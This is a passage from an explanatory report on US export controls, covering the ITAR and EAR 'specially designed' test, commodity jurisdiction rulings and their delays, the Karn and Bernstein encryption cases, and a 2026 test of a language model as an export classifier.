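A much larger settlement followed in August 2024, when the aerospace company RTX agreed to pay $200 million over 750 violations. These included unauthorized trips abroad with technical data. Defense One's *RTX fined $200M for exporting defense tech to China, Russia, Iran* (2024) quotes State as also citing a failure "to establish proper jurisdiction and classification". Many of the classification errors came from Rockwell Collins, an avionics company that had since become part of RTX. WTTL's *RTX* reports that Rockwell Collins staff placed defense articles under the EAR because they had misunderstood "specially designed" and its exclusions.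 As a result, the company bought thousands of circuit boards from China for use on American military platforms.

An exporter can also classify the finished product correctly and miss a munition inside it. An exporter could not tell from an airliner's size, speed or purpose that one of its instruments contained the QRS-11, a chip also used in the Maverick missile. The exporter has to know the classification of every component, including those inside instruments it buys from other companies. The QRS-11's status was not hard to find, because the manufacturer warned on its website that the chip needed a State Department export license.

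## Applying the "specially designed" test

Many entries on the US lists cover an item only if it is "specially designed" for some purpose. The ITAR define the phrase in section 120.41, and the EAR have their own, slightly different definition. Exporters need the definition only when an entry uses the phrase. If an entry names an item outright, as Category XIX does with the T700 engine, the definition cannot take that item off the list.

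Officials call the definition "catch and release". It begins with a broad description of what is specially designed and then lists exclusions. According to BIS (2013), the agencies chose this structure because they found it easier to describe what the phrase should exclude than what it should include.

### The test, step by step

eCFR's *Specially designed* gives the current ITAR text, which an exporter can apply as a sequence of questions:

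1. Does the USML entry use the phrase "specially designed"? If not, the test is irrelevant.
2. As a result of its development, does the item have properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or exceeding the performance levels, characteristics or functions in the entry? This is the first catch.
3. Is the item a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with a defense article? This is the second catch. If the answers to questions 2 and 3 are both no, the item is not specially designed.
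4. Is the item something else, such as a complete product or a material? If so, the releases below are not available, and a yes to question 2 is final.
5. Does any one of the five releases apply? If so, the part, component, accessory, attachment or software is not specially designed:
   - The State Department has ruled, in a commodity jurisdiction determination, that it is subject to the EAR.
   - It is a fastener, washer, spacer, insulator, grommet, bushing, spring, wire or solder.
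   - It has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as something used in a product that is or was in production and that the USML does not enumerate.
   - Its developer knew that it would be for use both with defense articles enumerated on the USML and with products that are not on the USML.
   - Its developer made it for general purposes, with no knowledge of a use in any particular product or type of product.

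"Enumerated" means that an entry other than a catch-all paragraph covers the item.

The first catch covers an item only if someone did something during development to give it the controlled performance, not just because it could serve a controlled purpose. Development includes everything before serial production, such as design research and prototypes. BIS illustrates this with entry 1A007, which covers equipment specially designed to set off explosives electrically. A garage door opener sends a coded signal that could trigger a charge, but its range is short and its coding is simple, so it falls outside the entry. A transmitter with a longer range, coding that resists interference and signals specific to blasting caps would fall inside it.

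The first catch can also cover civilian aircraft. Some airliners and jets used by heads of state carry equipment to defeat shoulder-fired missiles (Learn Export Compliance, *DDTC proposes streamlining controls for civil aircraft incorporating…*, 2026). The State Department considers an aircraft specially designed if it has the modifications needed to carry this equipment, even when the equipment is not on board. No release is available to an aircraft because it is a complete product, so in August 2026 State amended the USML entry to exclude some of these aircraft.

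The second catch is much wider. A 2012 draft would have covered a part only if it was "necessary" for a defense article to function as designed, and commenters asked whether that included the airbags or anti-lock brakes in a military vehicle. The agencies dropped the word, and the final version covers anything for use in or with a defense article, however insignificant. The State Department acknowledged that this would cover more than it intended to control and relied on the releases to exclude the rest.

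### How the releases work

The release for simple hardware applies regardless of what the part is made of or what it goes into, so a titanium bolt made for a stealth fighter qualifies. Companies asked the State Department to extend the release to small assemblies used in many kinds of product, but it refused because people could then interpret the same facts in several ways.

The release for equivalence to an item in production does not depend on why the part was developed. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) gives the example of a company that adapts a fuel pump from a lightly controlled civil aircraft for use in a military one. The two pumps are equivalent if the company changes the shape only to fit the available space, but not if it also uses stronger materials so that the pump can work at higher pressure. For software, "form" means the design, logic flow and algorithms, and BIS's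 guidance allows changes to these only for "fit", the ability to connect with something else.

The last two releases depend on what the developer knew, and the exporter has to prove it with documents from the time of development. The rule's examples are concept design information, marketing plans, declarations in patent applications, and contracts. The documents must establish the facts "in their totality", so one helpful memo might not outweigh many military contracts. If no documents survive, neither release is available, even if the developer's account is true.

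"Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly likely to happen. Officials can infer this awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning more. This broad definition makes it easier for a developer to claim mixed use, which requires showing that it knew of both kinds of use, and harder to claim general-purpose development, which requires showing that it knew of no particular use. If a company strongly suspects that its only customer will be a missile maker and deliberately avoids asking, it cannot call its product general-purpose.

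BIS's guidance on the general-purpose release is not entirely clear. In its FAQs, BIS addresses a part developed for machine tools, medical equipment and aircraft. It says the release covers general-purpose parts, but repeats that the developer must not have known the part was for use in a particular item or type of item. A developer who had those three types in mind would seem to fail that condition, and would be safer relying on the mixed-use release.

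A reseller of a 20-year-old component may not know why its developer made it. The reseller can still use the equivalence release, and can reconsider the other two releases if he or she finds the original documents.

### Where the Commerce version differs

The EAR definition, in 15 CFR 772.1, has the same structure but can give a different result. This is mainly because it depends on a link to products under little or no control, while the ITAR definition depends on a link to products that are not on the USML. In the table, "lightly controlled" items are those that the CCL controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, the lowest level of control on that list.

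| | ITAR | EAR | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second catch | For use with a defense article | For use with an item described on either list | Covers parts for dual-use items too |
| Prior ruling | Ruling by State that the part is subject to the EAR | Ruling by State, or a classification agreed by Commerce, State and Defense, that puts the part under EAR99 or an entry without the phrase | A part that State sends to a 600 series catch-all stays specially designed under the EAR |
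| Equivalence | To a part in a product not enumerated on the USML | To a part in a product enumerated on neither list, or lightly controlled | A part shared with a 600 series aircraft may pass the first test and fail the second |
| Mixed-use development | For defense articles and products off the USML | For items on the CCL and also unlisted or lightly controlled ones | A second military product under Commerce's control does not help |
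| Sixth release | None | For parts developed for lightly controlled and EAR99 products, or only for EAR99 products | Covers parts whose developers had only such products in mind |

Companies can use the interagency classification to argue that a part is too minor to control even if it meets none of the other releases, but all three departments must agree.

An exporter may have to apply the "specially designed" test three times, once under the ITAR, once for the 600 series and once for the rest of the CCL. The State Department gave the example of a part designed to be interchangeable between a USML aircraft and a 600 series aircraft. The part would fall outside the USML's catch-all paragraphs, but Commerce might still control it under 9A610.x.

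The test is also more complicated for parts of lightly controlled products. BIS gives the example of a gasket used in tractors under entry 9A990, which covers their specially designed parts. The gasket qualifies for release if an ordinary pick-up truck in production also uses it. If only the tractors use it, the equivalence release is not available, because the tractors cannot serve as the civilian comparison for their own parts.

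A few notes on the CCL exempt "specially designed" parts from control. For these notes, exporters apply only the catches. Applying the releases as well would remove the exemption from the most ordinary parts.

### Two identical fans, two results

Suppose two companies each develop the same small cooling fan for electronics boxes. No list entry names the fan, and no product in production uses an equivalent. Both companies plan to supply it for the F-35 fighter.

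Category VIII of the USML has a catch-all paragraph for parts specially designed for the F-35 and certain other aircraft. Both fans are for use in a defense article, so both meet the second catch. State has not ruled on either fan, fans are not on the list of simple hardware, and there is nothing in production to compare them with, so only the two releases based on development remain.

The first company wrote a design brief before it built a prototype. The brief names three intended uses: the F-35, a 600 series military transport aircraft and an ordinary pick-up truck. A marketing plan from the same month forecasts sales to truck makers. Together these documents show that the company knew the fan would be for use with both a defense article and products off the USML, so the fan is not specially designed under the ITAR. The company then checks the fan against 9A610.x. The fan is not specially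 designed under that entry either, because the brief names both a 600 series aircraft and an EAR99 truck. If no other CCL entry fits, the fan is EAR99.

The second company developed its fan under a contract with the F-35's manufacturer, and neither the contract nor anything else in its files mentions another use. The contract shows a particular military purpose, so the company cannot claim mixed-use or general-purpose development, and its fan is a defense article. This would not change if a sales manager wrote a memo two years later proposing to sell the fan to truck makers.

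The second company's fan might not stay under the ITAR. Once a pick-up truck containing the first company's fan goes into production, the second company can point out that its own fan is the same as a part in an unlisted product, and why it developed the fan no longer matters. Until then, its fan is controlled under the ITAR even though its competitor's identical fan is EAR99.

### What the test replaced

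Before 2013, the ITAR did not define "specially designed". The State Department relied on a general policy in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Policy on designating and determining defense articles and services*. It could designate an article as a defense article if the article was specifically designed, developed, configured, adapted or modified for a military application and had neither predominant civil applications nor a civil equivalent in performance. Even an article with civil uses could qualify if it had a military origin and enough military or intelligence applicability to make control necessary.

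Much of the trouble with the earlier standard came from the word "modified." According to The National Law Review's *State and Commerce Publish Final Rules Defining "Specially Designed" Military End-Items* (2013), that standard treated any item modified for a military product, even minimally, as a defense article. Under that reading, a civilian part became a defense article if a company moved a mounting hole so that the part would fit a fighter jet.

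Companies in the same industry read the rules differently. BIS found that many treated any slightly modified part as specially designed, while others thought that any performance in common with a civilian item was enough to free a part from control. Some applied a definition written for missile technology to all their products, and some applied a State ruling on one product to several product lines. The careful companies therefore bore costs that their competitors avoided. The disagreement was old, and two commenters cited minutes of a 1975 COCOM meeting to support their reading of the phrase.

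"Predominant" civil applications were also hard to establish. The State Department said many exporters could not know how a product's sales were split between civil and military buyers, or track how that split changed over the product's life. A part's status might have changed from year to year, depending on whether airlines or air forces bought more of it.

The Obama administration rewrote the test as part of its Export Control Reform. A draft from December 2010 still referred to parts used "exclusively or predominantly" with defense articles. In 2011 the agencies set nine objectives for a better definition. One was that exporters, prosecutors and juries should be able to apply it without having to "divine the intentions of the original designer". Another was that it should exclude simple parts such as springs, bolts and rivets. State and Commerce published their final definitions on April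 16, 2013, which took effect on October 15.

The equivalence release replaced the question of predominant use with the easier question of whether an unlisted product in production uses the same part. Intentions still mattered for the mixed-use and general-purpose releases, but exporters now had to prove them with documents.

The agencies also considered naming every controlled component, which would have made the phrase "specially designed" unnecessary. BIS asked the public about this in 2012 and received four comments, two of which stressed how difficult it would be. State wanted to use the phrase sparingly, but expected to need it for consistency with the Wassenaar lists and where it had no reasonable alternative.

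State reduced the number of entries that depended on the phrase "specially designed". In the aircraft category, for example, it listed the kinds of parts it still wanted to control and kept a catch-all only for certain aircraft, such as the B-2, F-22 and F-35. Specially designed parts for other military aircraft moved to the 600 series.

### How predictable the result is

BIS wanted a definition that would lead people with the same facts to the same answer about a part, and for many parts it probably does. A bolt is not specially designed, no matter who buys it. A part's status does not depend on whether its first customer was an air force or whether most of its current buyers are air forces. A manufacturer can compare its pump with one in a civil aircraft without interviewing the engineers who designed it. BIS also turned the definition into an online questionnaire, the *"Specially Designed"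 Decision Tool*.

The result is less certain for complete products. BIS decided against using "peculiarly responsible" as the only test for parts, partly because it would leave "too much room for subjectivity". But it is the only test for complete products, and misclassifying one may matter far more. The result could therefore depend on whether an AI system counts as a complete product or as software for use with something else.

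One commenter objected that the definition still focused on the designer's intentions instead of identifying the characteristics that give an item its military function. State agreed that it had not completely eliminated the reliance on intent but said it had kept it to a minimum. The objection is sound where two identical parts are treated differently, as the fans are, because they are equally dangerous in foreign hands and differ only in their paperwork.

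Other critics expected the new definition to control more than the old one. ION, which makes equipment for seismic surveys, argued that the 2012 proposal would tighten controls on items already on the CCL. BIS accepted that the number of controlled items might rise, and described the demand for documents as "a more aggressive control stance" than many companies thought they were under. It considered the change worthwhile because the rules would be more reliable and easier to follow.

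Another commenter predicted that different exporters would still classify the same part differently. State acknowledged the concern but expected the long-term benefits to outweigh it. The Rockwell Collins errors show that even a large avionics company could misread the exclusions, but not how often this happens.

The government has continued to use the phrase for new weapons. In 2025 it made permanent its controls on items specially designed for the F-47, a new fighter (DDTC, 2025). State also added several engines to a catch-all for specially designed parts (Holland & Knight, 2025). By contrast, State's October 2024 proposed rule on missiles and spacecraft, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)*, included removing "specially designed" as a criterion.

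### What a developer can influence

The developer of a part, or of software for use in another product, can considerably influence its classification by deciding early what it is for and recording that decision. The mixed-use release sets no minimum share for civil sales. If a company truly expects to sell a sensor housing to both missile makers and car makers, and its documents show this, the housing can qualify for the release even if missile makers later buy nearly all of it. Companies therefore benefit from involving an export lawyer when design begins, rather than when the first foreign order arrives.

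A developer's documents can influence the outcome only within limits. Inventing a civilian market does not count as knowing of one, and officials can check a convenient sentence in a design brief against the contracts and marketing plans in the same file. Even good documents cannot exempt an item that the USML names, or make a complete product eligible for releases that cover only parts, accessories and software.

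A company also cannot design a weak version of a part, put it into production and then upgrade it while keeping the original classification. A commenter raised this possibility in 2012. Under the final rule, a part remains "in production" after improvements such as greater reliability or lower cost, but a new version that changes the part's basic performance or capability counts as in development until that version enters production.

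A developer can still get a militarily important part released by planning a real civilian use for it from the start. BIS responds that if a part is important enough to control regardless of its designer's intent, the government must list it by name. But officials can do that only after they learn that the part exists and recognize its importance.

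## Asking the government for a commodity jurisdiction ruling

Exporters who cannot tell whether an item is on the USML can ask the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction (CJ) determination. BIS's *What is a Commodity Jurisdiction request* explains that the determination establishes whether State or Commerce has licensing authority over the item. The exporter may still need a license from whichever department has authority.

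Asking for a ruling is voluntary. eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction* also lets a company use the procedure to ask State to take an item off the USML. State must notify Congress at least 30 days before removing an item.

### Filing a request

Anyone may file a request, including a foreign government or a company that has never registered with State, but State generally accepts requests only from the manufacturer or someone with the manufacturer's written authorization. This is because the manufacturer usually knows most about the product's development and sales. If the manufacturer is unavailable or does not reply, the applicant can explain this in a letter, and State decides whether to proceed.

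In early 2026 members of the public asked the State Department to relax this rule so that concerned citizens could use the procedure to report unauthorized exports. The department declined in its *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2026) and told them to send tips by email or phone instead. An outsider who thinks a company's AI model is a munition therefore can't normally get a ruling against the company's wishes, but a tip might lead the department to look into it.

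Applicants use form DS-4076, which has 16 blocks. Under the State Department's *Instructions for Preparing and Submitting Form DS-4076*, they must:

- describe what the item is, what it does and how it works
- describe any military, intelligence or civil applications
- state whether they developed it knowing that it would be for use with defense articles, with other products or with both
- identify who paid for the development, and attach any US government contract
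- list military and civil sales over the past five years, with the buyers and uses.

Applicants can also propose a USML category or an ECCN and give their reasons. The questions about development follow the releases in the "specially designed" test, so a company that kept good design records can reuse them here.

For software, applicants attach a flowchart of the program's structure and give the programming language, the percentages of high-level and machine code, and whether the algorithms can be separated from the data. These questions suit conventional programs. An AI developer could easily describe a model's purpose, but the weights aren't written in a programming language and can't be meaningfully divided into high-level and machine code. Applicants must also give a version number or date. The instructions contain no rule on whether a ruling carries over to later versions, which would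 matter for a model updated every few months.

State can return an incomplete request without ruling on it. A company may keep exporting while it waits for a ruling, but State strongly encourages treating the item as subject to the ITAR in the meantime. Keysight paid to settle alleged violations that included exports it made during its review.

### How the departments decide

eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests*, which is section 120.12 of the ITAR, requires State to consult Defense and Commerce, and other agencies and industry where appropriate. To decide whether an item meets a USML entry or matches the performance of a listed article, officials consider its form and fit, its function and performance capability, and the applicant's other information, including the history of its design, development and use. The rule does not rank these factors.

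For software, "function" means what the program does, either in direct relation to a defense article or on its own. "Performance capability" means how well it does that, according to an older version of the rule on FindLaw. A program's performance is therefore relevant even if the program has no connection to a weapon.

The third ground for control is that an item provides a critical military or intelligence advantage. Design history is not a factor in that assessment, so good evidence of civilian intentions would probably help a developer less there.

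State must give a preliminary response within 10 working days of receiving a complete request. The rule sets no deadline for the final ruling, but an applicant still waiting for one after 45 days may ask in writing for expedited processing.

An applicant who disagrees with the ruling can appeal within the State Department, which made it. The first appeal goes to the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Defense Trade Controls, who must answer within 30 days. The next goes to the Assistant Secretary for Political-Military Affairs, and the rule sets no time limit for it.

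If the three departments disagree among themselves, they follow "established procedures", which the rule does not describe. GAO described them in 2002. They came from guidance that the National Security Council issued in 1996, after disputes between State and Commerce and after Commerce had wrongly classified missile technology that then went to China. The steps were:

1. State sends the request to Defense and Commerce, which have up to 45 days to recommend a jurisdiction.
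2. State makes an initial determination by day 55, even if the other departments have not replied.
3. Defense and Commerce have five days to object. If neither does, the determination becomes final.
4. If they object, they can take the dispute to higher levels within State and ultimately to the President.
5. State issues the ruling within 95 days of the request.

State generally publishes the manufacturer's name, the product's name and description, the ruling and its date, according to the State Department's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submission* from 2026. Applicants can ask it to withhold some of this. The published information does not include State's reasons, so a competitor can see how State ruled on one product but not how it would rule on a slightly different one.

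### Why a Commerce classification does not settle jurisdiction

A company can also ask BIS which ECCN applies to its product. Companies have confused this procedure with a commodity jurisdiction request, but BIS assumes the applicant has already established that the item is not on the USML.

| | CJ determination | Commerce classification |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the item on the USML? | Which ECCN describes the item, if any? |
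| Who decides | State, after consulting Defense and Commerce | BIS, in most cases alone |
| Time limit in the rules | 10 working days for a preliminary response, none for the ruling | 14 calendar days |
| Settles which department has jurisdiction | Yes | No |

BIS acknowledged in *The Jurisdictional Scope of Commodity Classification Determinations and Advisory Opinions* (2010) that it has no authority to rule on commodity jurisdiction. It also began to warn on every classification that the document is not a government determination that the item is outside the ITAR. A company can therefore still violate the ITAR by exporting a munition under an ECCN from BIS.

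The main rule on classification requests expressly provides that a reply from BIS does not settle jurisdiction. The regulations are still not perfectly clear, because under BIS's *Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions*, a reply may tell the applicant "whether or not the item is subject to" the EAR. An exporter who read only that rule might think the reply settled jurisdiction.

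BIS lets developers request confirmation that an AI model falls outside 4E091, the 2025 entry for model weights, but a favorable answer would not establish that the model was off the USML. Only BIS can issue an official ECCN, so a company that gets a favorable ruling from State may still have to ask BIS which entry applies.

### Delays and misclassified items

The State Department issued 802 commodity jurisdiction determinations between October 1997 and May 2001, or about 220 a year. GAO found that 62 percent took longer than the 95 days allowed. The median determination took 118 days, and a quarter took twice the limit.

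Much of the delay came from the other departments. Commerce took a median of 81 days to send its recommendation and Defense took 69, when both were supposed to take no more than 45. Officials in both departments said CJ requests were a low priority, and Defense had one person administering them. State put another 33 requests, all for space-related items, on hold while the departments argued over what a new satellite law meant.

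When both Commerce and Defense made a recommendation, they disagreed 35 percent of the time, and State then took a median of 51 more days. Companies mostly file when the answer is unclear, so that rate doesn't apply to all exports. But many AI models would probably be unclear cases too.

One company told GAO that it could not compete for a significant contract in China because it had waited more than a year for a ruling. State eventually decided that the product fell under Commerce's jurisdiction, as it did in 36 percent of the cases in the period.

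GAO also found that Commerce completed 12,457 classification requests between fiscal years 1998 and 2001 and referred only 40 to State and Defense. The departments agreed that 12 of the 40 involved State-controlled items and 9 involved Commerce-controlled ones. Another 18 needed a commodity jurisdiction review, and a company withdrew the remaining request.

GAO identified another 253 requests that appeared to meet Commerce's criteria for referral. In 212 of them, Commerce told the company that State controlled the item or should review it, but did not refer the request to State. Some of the companies then did not register with State, although the law required it.

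In several other cases, Commerce did give an ECCN to an item that State controlled. In one, the classification let a company export explosive detectors to most destinations without a license. A competitor that had been getting licenses from State for the same devices reported this, and State ruled that the devices were defense articles. Until that ruling, the company with the wrong classification could deliver faster.

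Such errors are hard to find. About two-thirds of Commerce's classifications were for items that generally needed no license for most destinations, so Defense would never have seen an application. A senior State official said these exporters could be hard to penalize, because the government had directed them to the Commerce system.

Commerce rejected the findings and denied that it had misclassified anything. The 1996 guidance required Commerce to refer items "derived from" military technology, and part of the dispute was about which items that covered. Commerce referred only items recently adapted for civilian use. Defense wanted to see anything with a military origin, however old, and believed that this described most of the Commerce Control List. A rule based on where a technology came from needs a limit on how far back officials look.

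The departments did not carry out most of the recommendations. According to GAO's follow-up, they did not revise their guidance, and State added no staff although it was still missing its deadlines. In April 2008 GAO told Congress that State and Commerce still disagreed about jurisdiction and that Commerce had treated another State-controlled item as Commerce-controlled.

More recent figures cover the number of requests but not how long they take. In 2019 the State Department expected about 600 requests a year and had nine people working on them, at a cost of about $1.04 million. In 2026 it expected about 300 and had three people working on them, at a cost of about $422,000. If the staff counts are comparable, the expected load rose from about 67 requests per person a year to about 100.

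State lowered both estimates to match the number of requests it was receiving, and it credits changes to the USML with reducing the need to file. Two companies told GAO in interviews that delays had made them reluctant to file again, which may also help explain the drop in requests.

State also estimates that each request takes the applicant four hours, assuming the company already has the information. That seems low for a complicated product with years of contracts and sales. State began publishing average processing times in July 2025, but only for licenses (Miller, 2025, *DDTC Launches License Statistics Tracker*). GAO's figures on CJ delays are more than 20 years old, so the current wait could be much shorter or longer.

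### The same code in a book and on a diskette

In 1994 encryption software was on the USML because foreign governments could use it to hide their messages from American intelligence. That February an engineer named Philip Karn asked State for a ruling on *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that included printed source code for several ciphers. State answered within three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction, but said the ruling did not cover diskettes of the code. Karn then requested a ruling on a diskette containing the printed code, and State ruled that it was a defense article.

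The State Department (1994) rejected Karn's first appeal because Category XIII of the USML covered cryptographic software capable of keeping information secret, and Karn had written that the diskette was for people who wanted to add encryption to their applications. Karn argued that the code was in the public domain. State replied that the public-domain exemption applied only to technical data, and that the ITAR did not treat cryptographic software as technical data. The diskette could therefore be a controlled product even though the book, which contained the same code, was public information.

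The first appeal took almost four months and the second took more than six. The State Department (1995) rejected the second in June 1995, 15 months after Karn asked about the diskette. He sued in September.

The Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing the government's designation of defense articles "in regulations". In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Karn argued that the bar covered only the writing of the USML, and that a court could still decide whether State had applied the list correctly to his diskette. District Judge Charles Richey disagreed. He reasoned that designating an item involves both describing a type of product and confirming that a particular product fits the description. Since courts already could not review similar decisions by Commerce, he thought it would be strange to give them more power over munitions than over dual-use items. He also feared that every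 disappointed exporter would sue.

Karn's argument has some support in the law's text, since a letter to one applicant is not a regulation. But Richey's reading better fits the law's purpose of leaving these decisions to the executive branch.

Both sides agreed that the law did not bar constitutional claims, but Karn lost those too. Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment protects source code. He upheld the control because the government was concerned with what people abroad could do with the code, not with the ideas it expressed. Karn pointed out that the code was already available abroad, including on the internet, but Richey treated the value of the control as a foreign policy judgment that he would not second-guess.

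Karn also called it irrational to treat the book and the diskette differently. The constitutional test for this claim required only a reasonable fit between the government's aim and its method. Richey found that fit because Karn himself had admitted that the printed code took more time and effort to use, since someone had to type or scan it first. This explains why the distinction was legal, but it hardly shows that the control worked, because a foreign intelligence service could have had someone type in the code.

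Karn appealed, but the President moved control of most encryption exports to the Commerce Department before the appeals court ruled. The D.C. Circuit then sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules without deciding the constitutional questions (*Karn v. US Department of State*, 1997).

Karn then asked Commerce to classify the diskette. In August 1997 the Commerce Department (1997) placed it under ECCN 5D002, so electronic copies still needed a license for every country except Canada, while printed copies needed none. Commerce said it controlled encryption code for its "functional capacity rather than for any possible informational value". Three programs on the diskette would have been EAR99 by themselves, but Commerce controlled the whole diskette because of the others.

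In February 1999 a new judge ordered a hearing only on whether the book and the diskette differed materially for someone trying to produce a working encryption program (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Karn v. United States Department of State*). The court never resolved that question. New rules in January 2000 made publicly available encryption code effectively free to export, and Karn let the court dismiss the suit as moot (Karn, 2000, *The Applied Cryptography Case*).

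No appeals court therefore decided in Karn's case whether judges can review a CJ determination. A company challenging one today would have to overcome Richey's reasoning or make a constitutional claim. It might do better to argue that State plainly exceeded its statutory powers, because Richey accepted that courts are more willing to hear such claims.

Commerce's reasoning about function would apply even more strongly to model weights. People can learn from reading source code, as Schneier's readers did, but hardly anyone reads billions of weights for information.

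### Testing a language model as a classifier

Classification consists largely of comparing documents with rules, so an AI system might be able to do it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organization, tested this in 2026 with Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8. The test, reported in *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, covered only Commerce classifications, not commodity jurisdiction.

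The researchers gave the model a few example questions and a tool for looking up federal regulations. They examined the answers for patterns and did not calculate an accuracy score. The model combined the Commerce Control List with definitions from elsewhere in the EAR, and it converted units correctly. It recognized an Nvidia circuit board for AI computing from a picture alone. It identified a controlled chipmaking machine by its product name, even though a researcher had mistyped it.

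The main weakness was that the model sometimes relied on hints in the questions. In one answer, it noted that the figures in the item's description matched the thresholds in a particular ECCN. Real data sheets contain many irrelevant figures and are not written with an ECCN in mind. IAPS called the results promising but recommended a pilot program at BIS and tests with realistic documents, unusual items and models from several companies.

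IAPS sets the acceptable level of errors at zero. A person would have to check the output of any model that made mistakes, and IAPS argues that checking a classification takes as much work as doing it, so the model would save no labor. This is plausible because, although confirming that an item fits a proposed ECCN may be quick, the order of review also requires the checker to confirm that no earlier entry applies, which means repeating most of the search.

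IAPS also concludes that a model must be at least as reliable as a human licensing officer, which is a lower standard than zero errors. GAO's audit found that human officers make mistakes. A model that made fewer mistakes could be an improvement, as long as someone remained responsible for them.

Testing a model on commodity jurisdiction would be harder because the relevant evidence includes contracts and design records that only the manufacturer may have, and State does not normally publish its reasons. Researchers could compare a model's answers with State's past rulings, but where Commerce and Defense disagreed, a mismatch would not necessarily mean the model was wrong.

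## Moving an item from one list to the other

A commodity jurisdiction ruling determines which of the existing lists covers a particular product. To move a class of products, the government has to change the lists. It usually does this by regulation, but Congress has also done it by law.

### How a transfer works

Section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act requires the President to review the USML periodically and determine which items no longer warrant control. In practice, the State Department conducts the review, finding candidates through public comments, consultations with other departments, commodity jurisdiction requests and its own monitoring of technology. Under its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), an item belongs on the list if it provides a critical military or intelligence advantage or, if it is a weapon, has an inherently military function.

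If State decides that an item no longer meets this standard, the transfer has four steps:

1. The President notifies the foreign affairs committees of both houses of Congress at least 30 days before the removal.
2. State publishes a rule removing the item from the USML.
3. Commerce publishes a matching rule that adds the item to the CCL, if no existing entry already covers it and officials still want to control it.
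4. Exporters can apply for Commerce licenses at once. BIS holds any finished application until the removal takes effect, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC to Finalize USML Changes, Create Underwater Drone License Exemption*.

In one of these notices, printed in the Congressional Record (2019), State told the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that it intended to transfer "certain classes of item" to the CCL. About two months later, in January 2020, the departments published the rules that moved many firearms to Commerce.

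The notice gives Congress time to object but no vote, so members who want to stop a transfer have to pass a law. The 30-day wait applies only to removals, which makes it easier to add an item than to remove one. The State Department (2026) maintains that the law barring courts from reviewing additions to the USML also bars them from reviewing removals. If that is right, people who think a weapon should have stayed on the list have as little recourse as Philip Karn had when he wanted his diskette taken off it.

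### Encryption: a new regulator first, looser rules later

By the mid-1990s, businesses and private citizens were using encryption to protect their data, but the USML still covered most encryption software. On November 15, 1996, President Clinton ordered all encryption products moved to the Commerce Control List, except those designed or modified for military use (Clinton, 1996, *Memorandum on Encryption Export Policy*). He cited growing civilian use and the market's value to the American economy, and judged that Commerce could control these exports without harming national security.

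Commerce's rule took effect six weeks later, but it did little to free exporters. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), many products, like Karn's diskette, still needed a license for every country except Canada. The bureau, which later became BIS, also switched off several of the usual Commerce exemptions for these products:

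- The *de minimis* rule did not apply, so a small American share of a foreign product's value no longer freed it from control.
- Encryption code in electronic form stayed under control even if it was publicly available.
- Exporters could not use the procedure for lifting controls on items that foreign companies also sold. Clinton had determined that exports could cause harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad.

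The administration offered to let companies export products with keys of up to 56 bits for two years if they committed to building or selling "key recovery" products. These would let officials with legal authority read encrypted messages without the user's cooperation or knowledge. Companies had to renew their permission every six months by meeting milestones in a bureau-approved plan. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ (about 72 quadrillion) possible values, 65,536 times as many as a 40-bit key, the length for which the bureau offered its quickest review of mass-market software.

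In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of encryption of any strength to nongovernment buyers in all but a few embargoed countries, generally after a technical review. Retail products could go to foreign governments too. Publicly available source code needed no review if its users owed no fee for commercial products built with it, but the person posting it had to email the bureau the web address. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Simplification* (2008) removed the license exception for key recovery as obsolete.

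Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, attribute the new rules to a long struggle between the computer industry and the government, and report that the industry saw them as a victory. Their later article, *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, adds that the growth of open-source software had made software in general harder to control. Civilian demand and industry pressure therefore drove both changes, but they came more than three years apart. An AI company that got its model moved from State to Commerce might similarly find that most of the restrictions still applied.

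### Bernstein and source code as speech

The government was also fighting over encryption in court. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle using a one-way hash function, which turns an input into a short output that is impractical to reverse. The ITAR controlled encryption software but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this absurd, and wrote Snuffle partly to show how easily someone could turn a hash function into encryption software.

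The State Department told him that he needed a license to publish the source code, a set of instructions in English and an academic paper on the method. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department dropped its claim that the paper needed a license.

Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. She struck down the State Department's encryption rules that December and Commerce's replacement rules in August 1997. In May 1999, the Ninth Circuit upheld her second decision by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*.

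Judge Betty Fletcher wrote for the majority that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a license before publication was therefore a "prior restraint", which American courts rarely allow. Commerce could refuse a license on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy. No deadline applied once a case went to the President, and an applicant who lost could not go to court.

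The government replied, as it had in Karn's case, that it controlled the code because of what the code did, regardless of the ideas it expressed. Fletcher thought this argument was too broad. Computers would soon obey spoken commands, she reasoned, and the government could then claim the power to license speech because a machine might act on it.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people want encryption code in order to run it and that few could understand it by reading it. He accepted that Bernstein might have a good claim about his own academic work, but not that this justified striking down the rules for everyone. Fletcher's reasoning fits Snuffle well, since the published code left out the hash function and could not encrypt anything by itself, but Nelson's is more persuasive for a finished program. The majority also said that much software is not expressive. It left open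 the status of object code, and model weights are more like object code than source code.

The ruling never became a lasting precedent because the court withdrew it to rehear the case before a larger panel, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government then issued the January 2000 rules, and the court sent the case back to Patel, who ruled in 2003 that Bernstein lacked standing to challenge the new rules.

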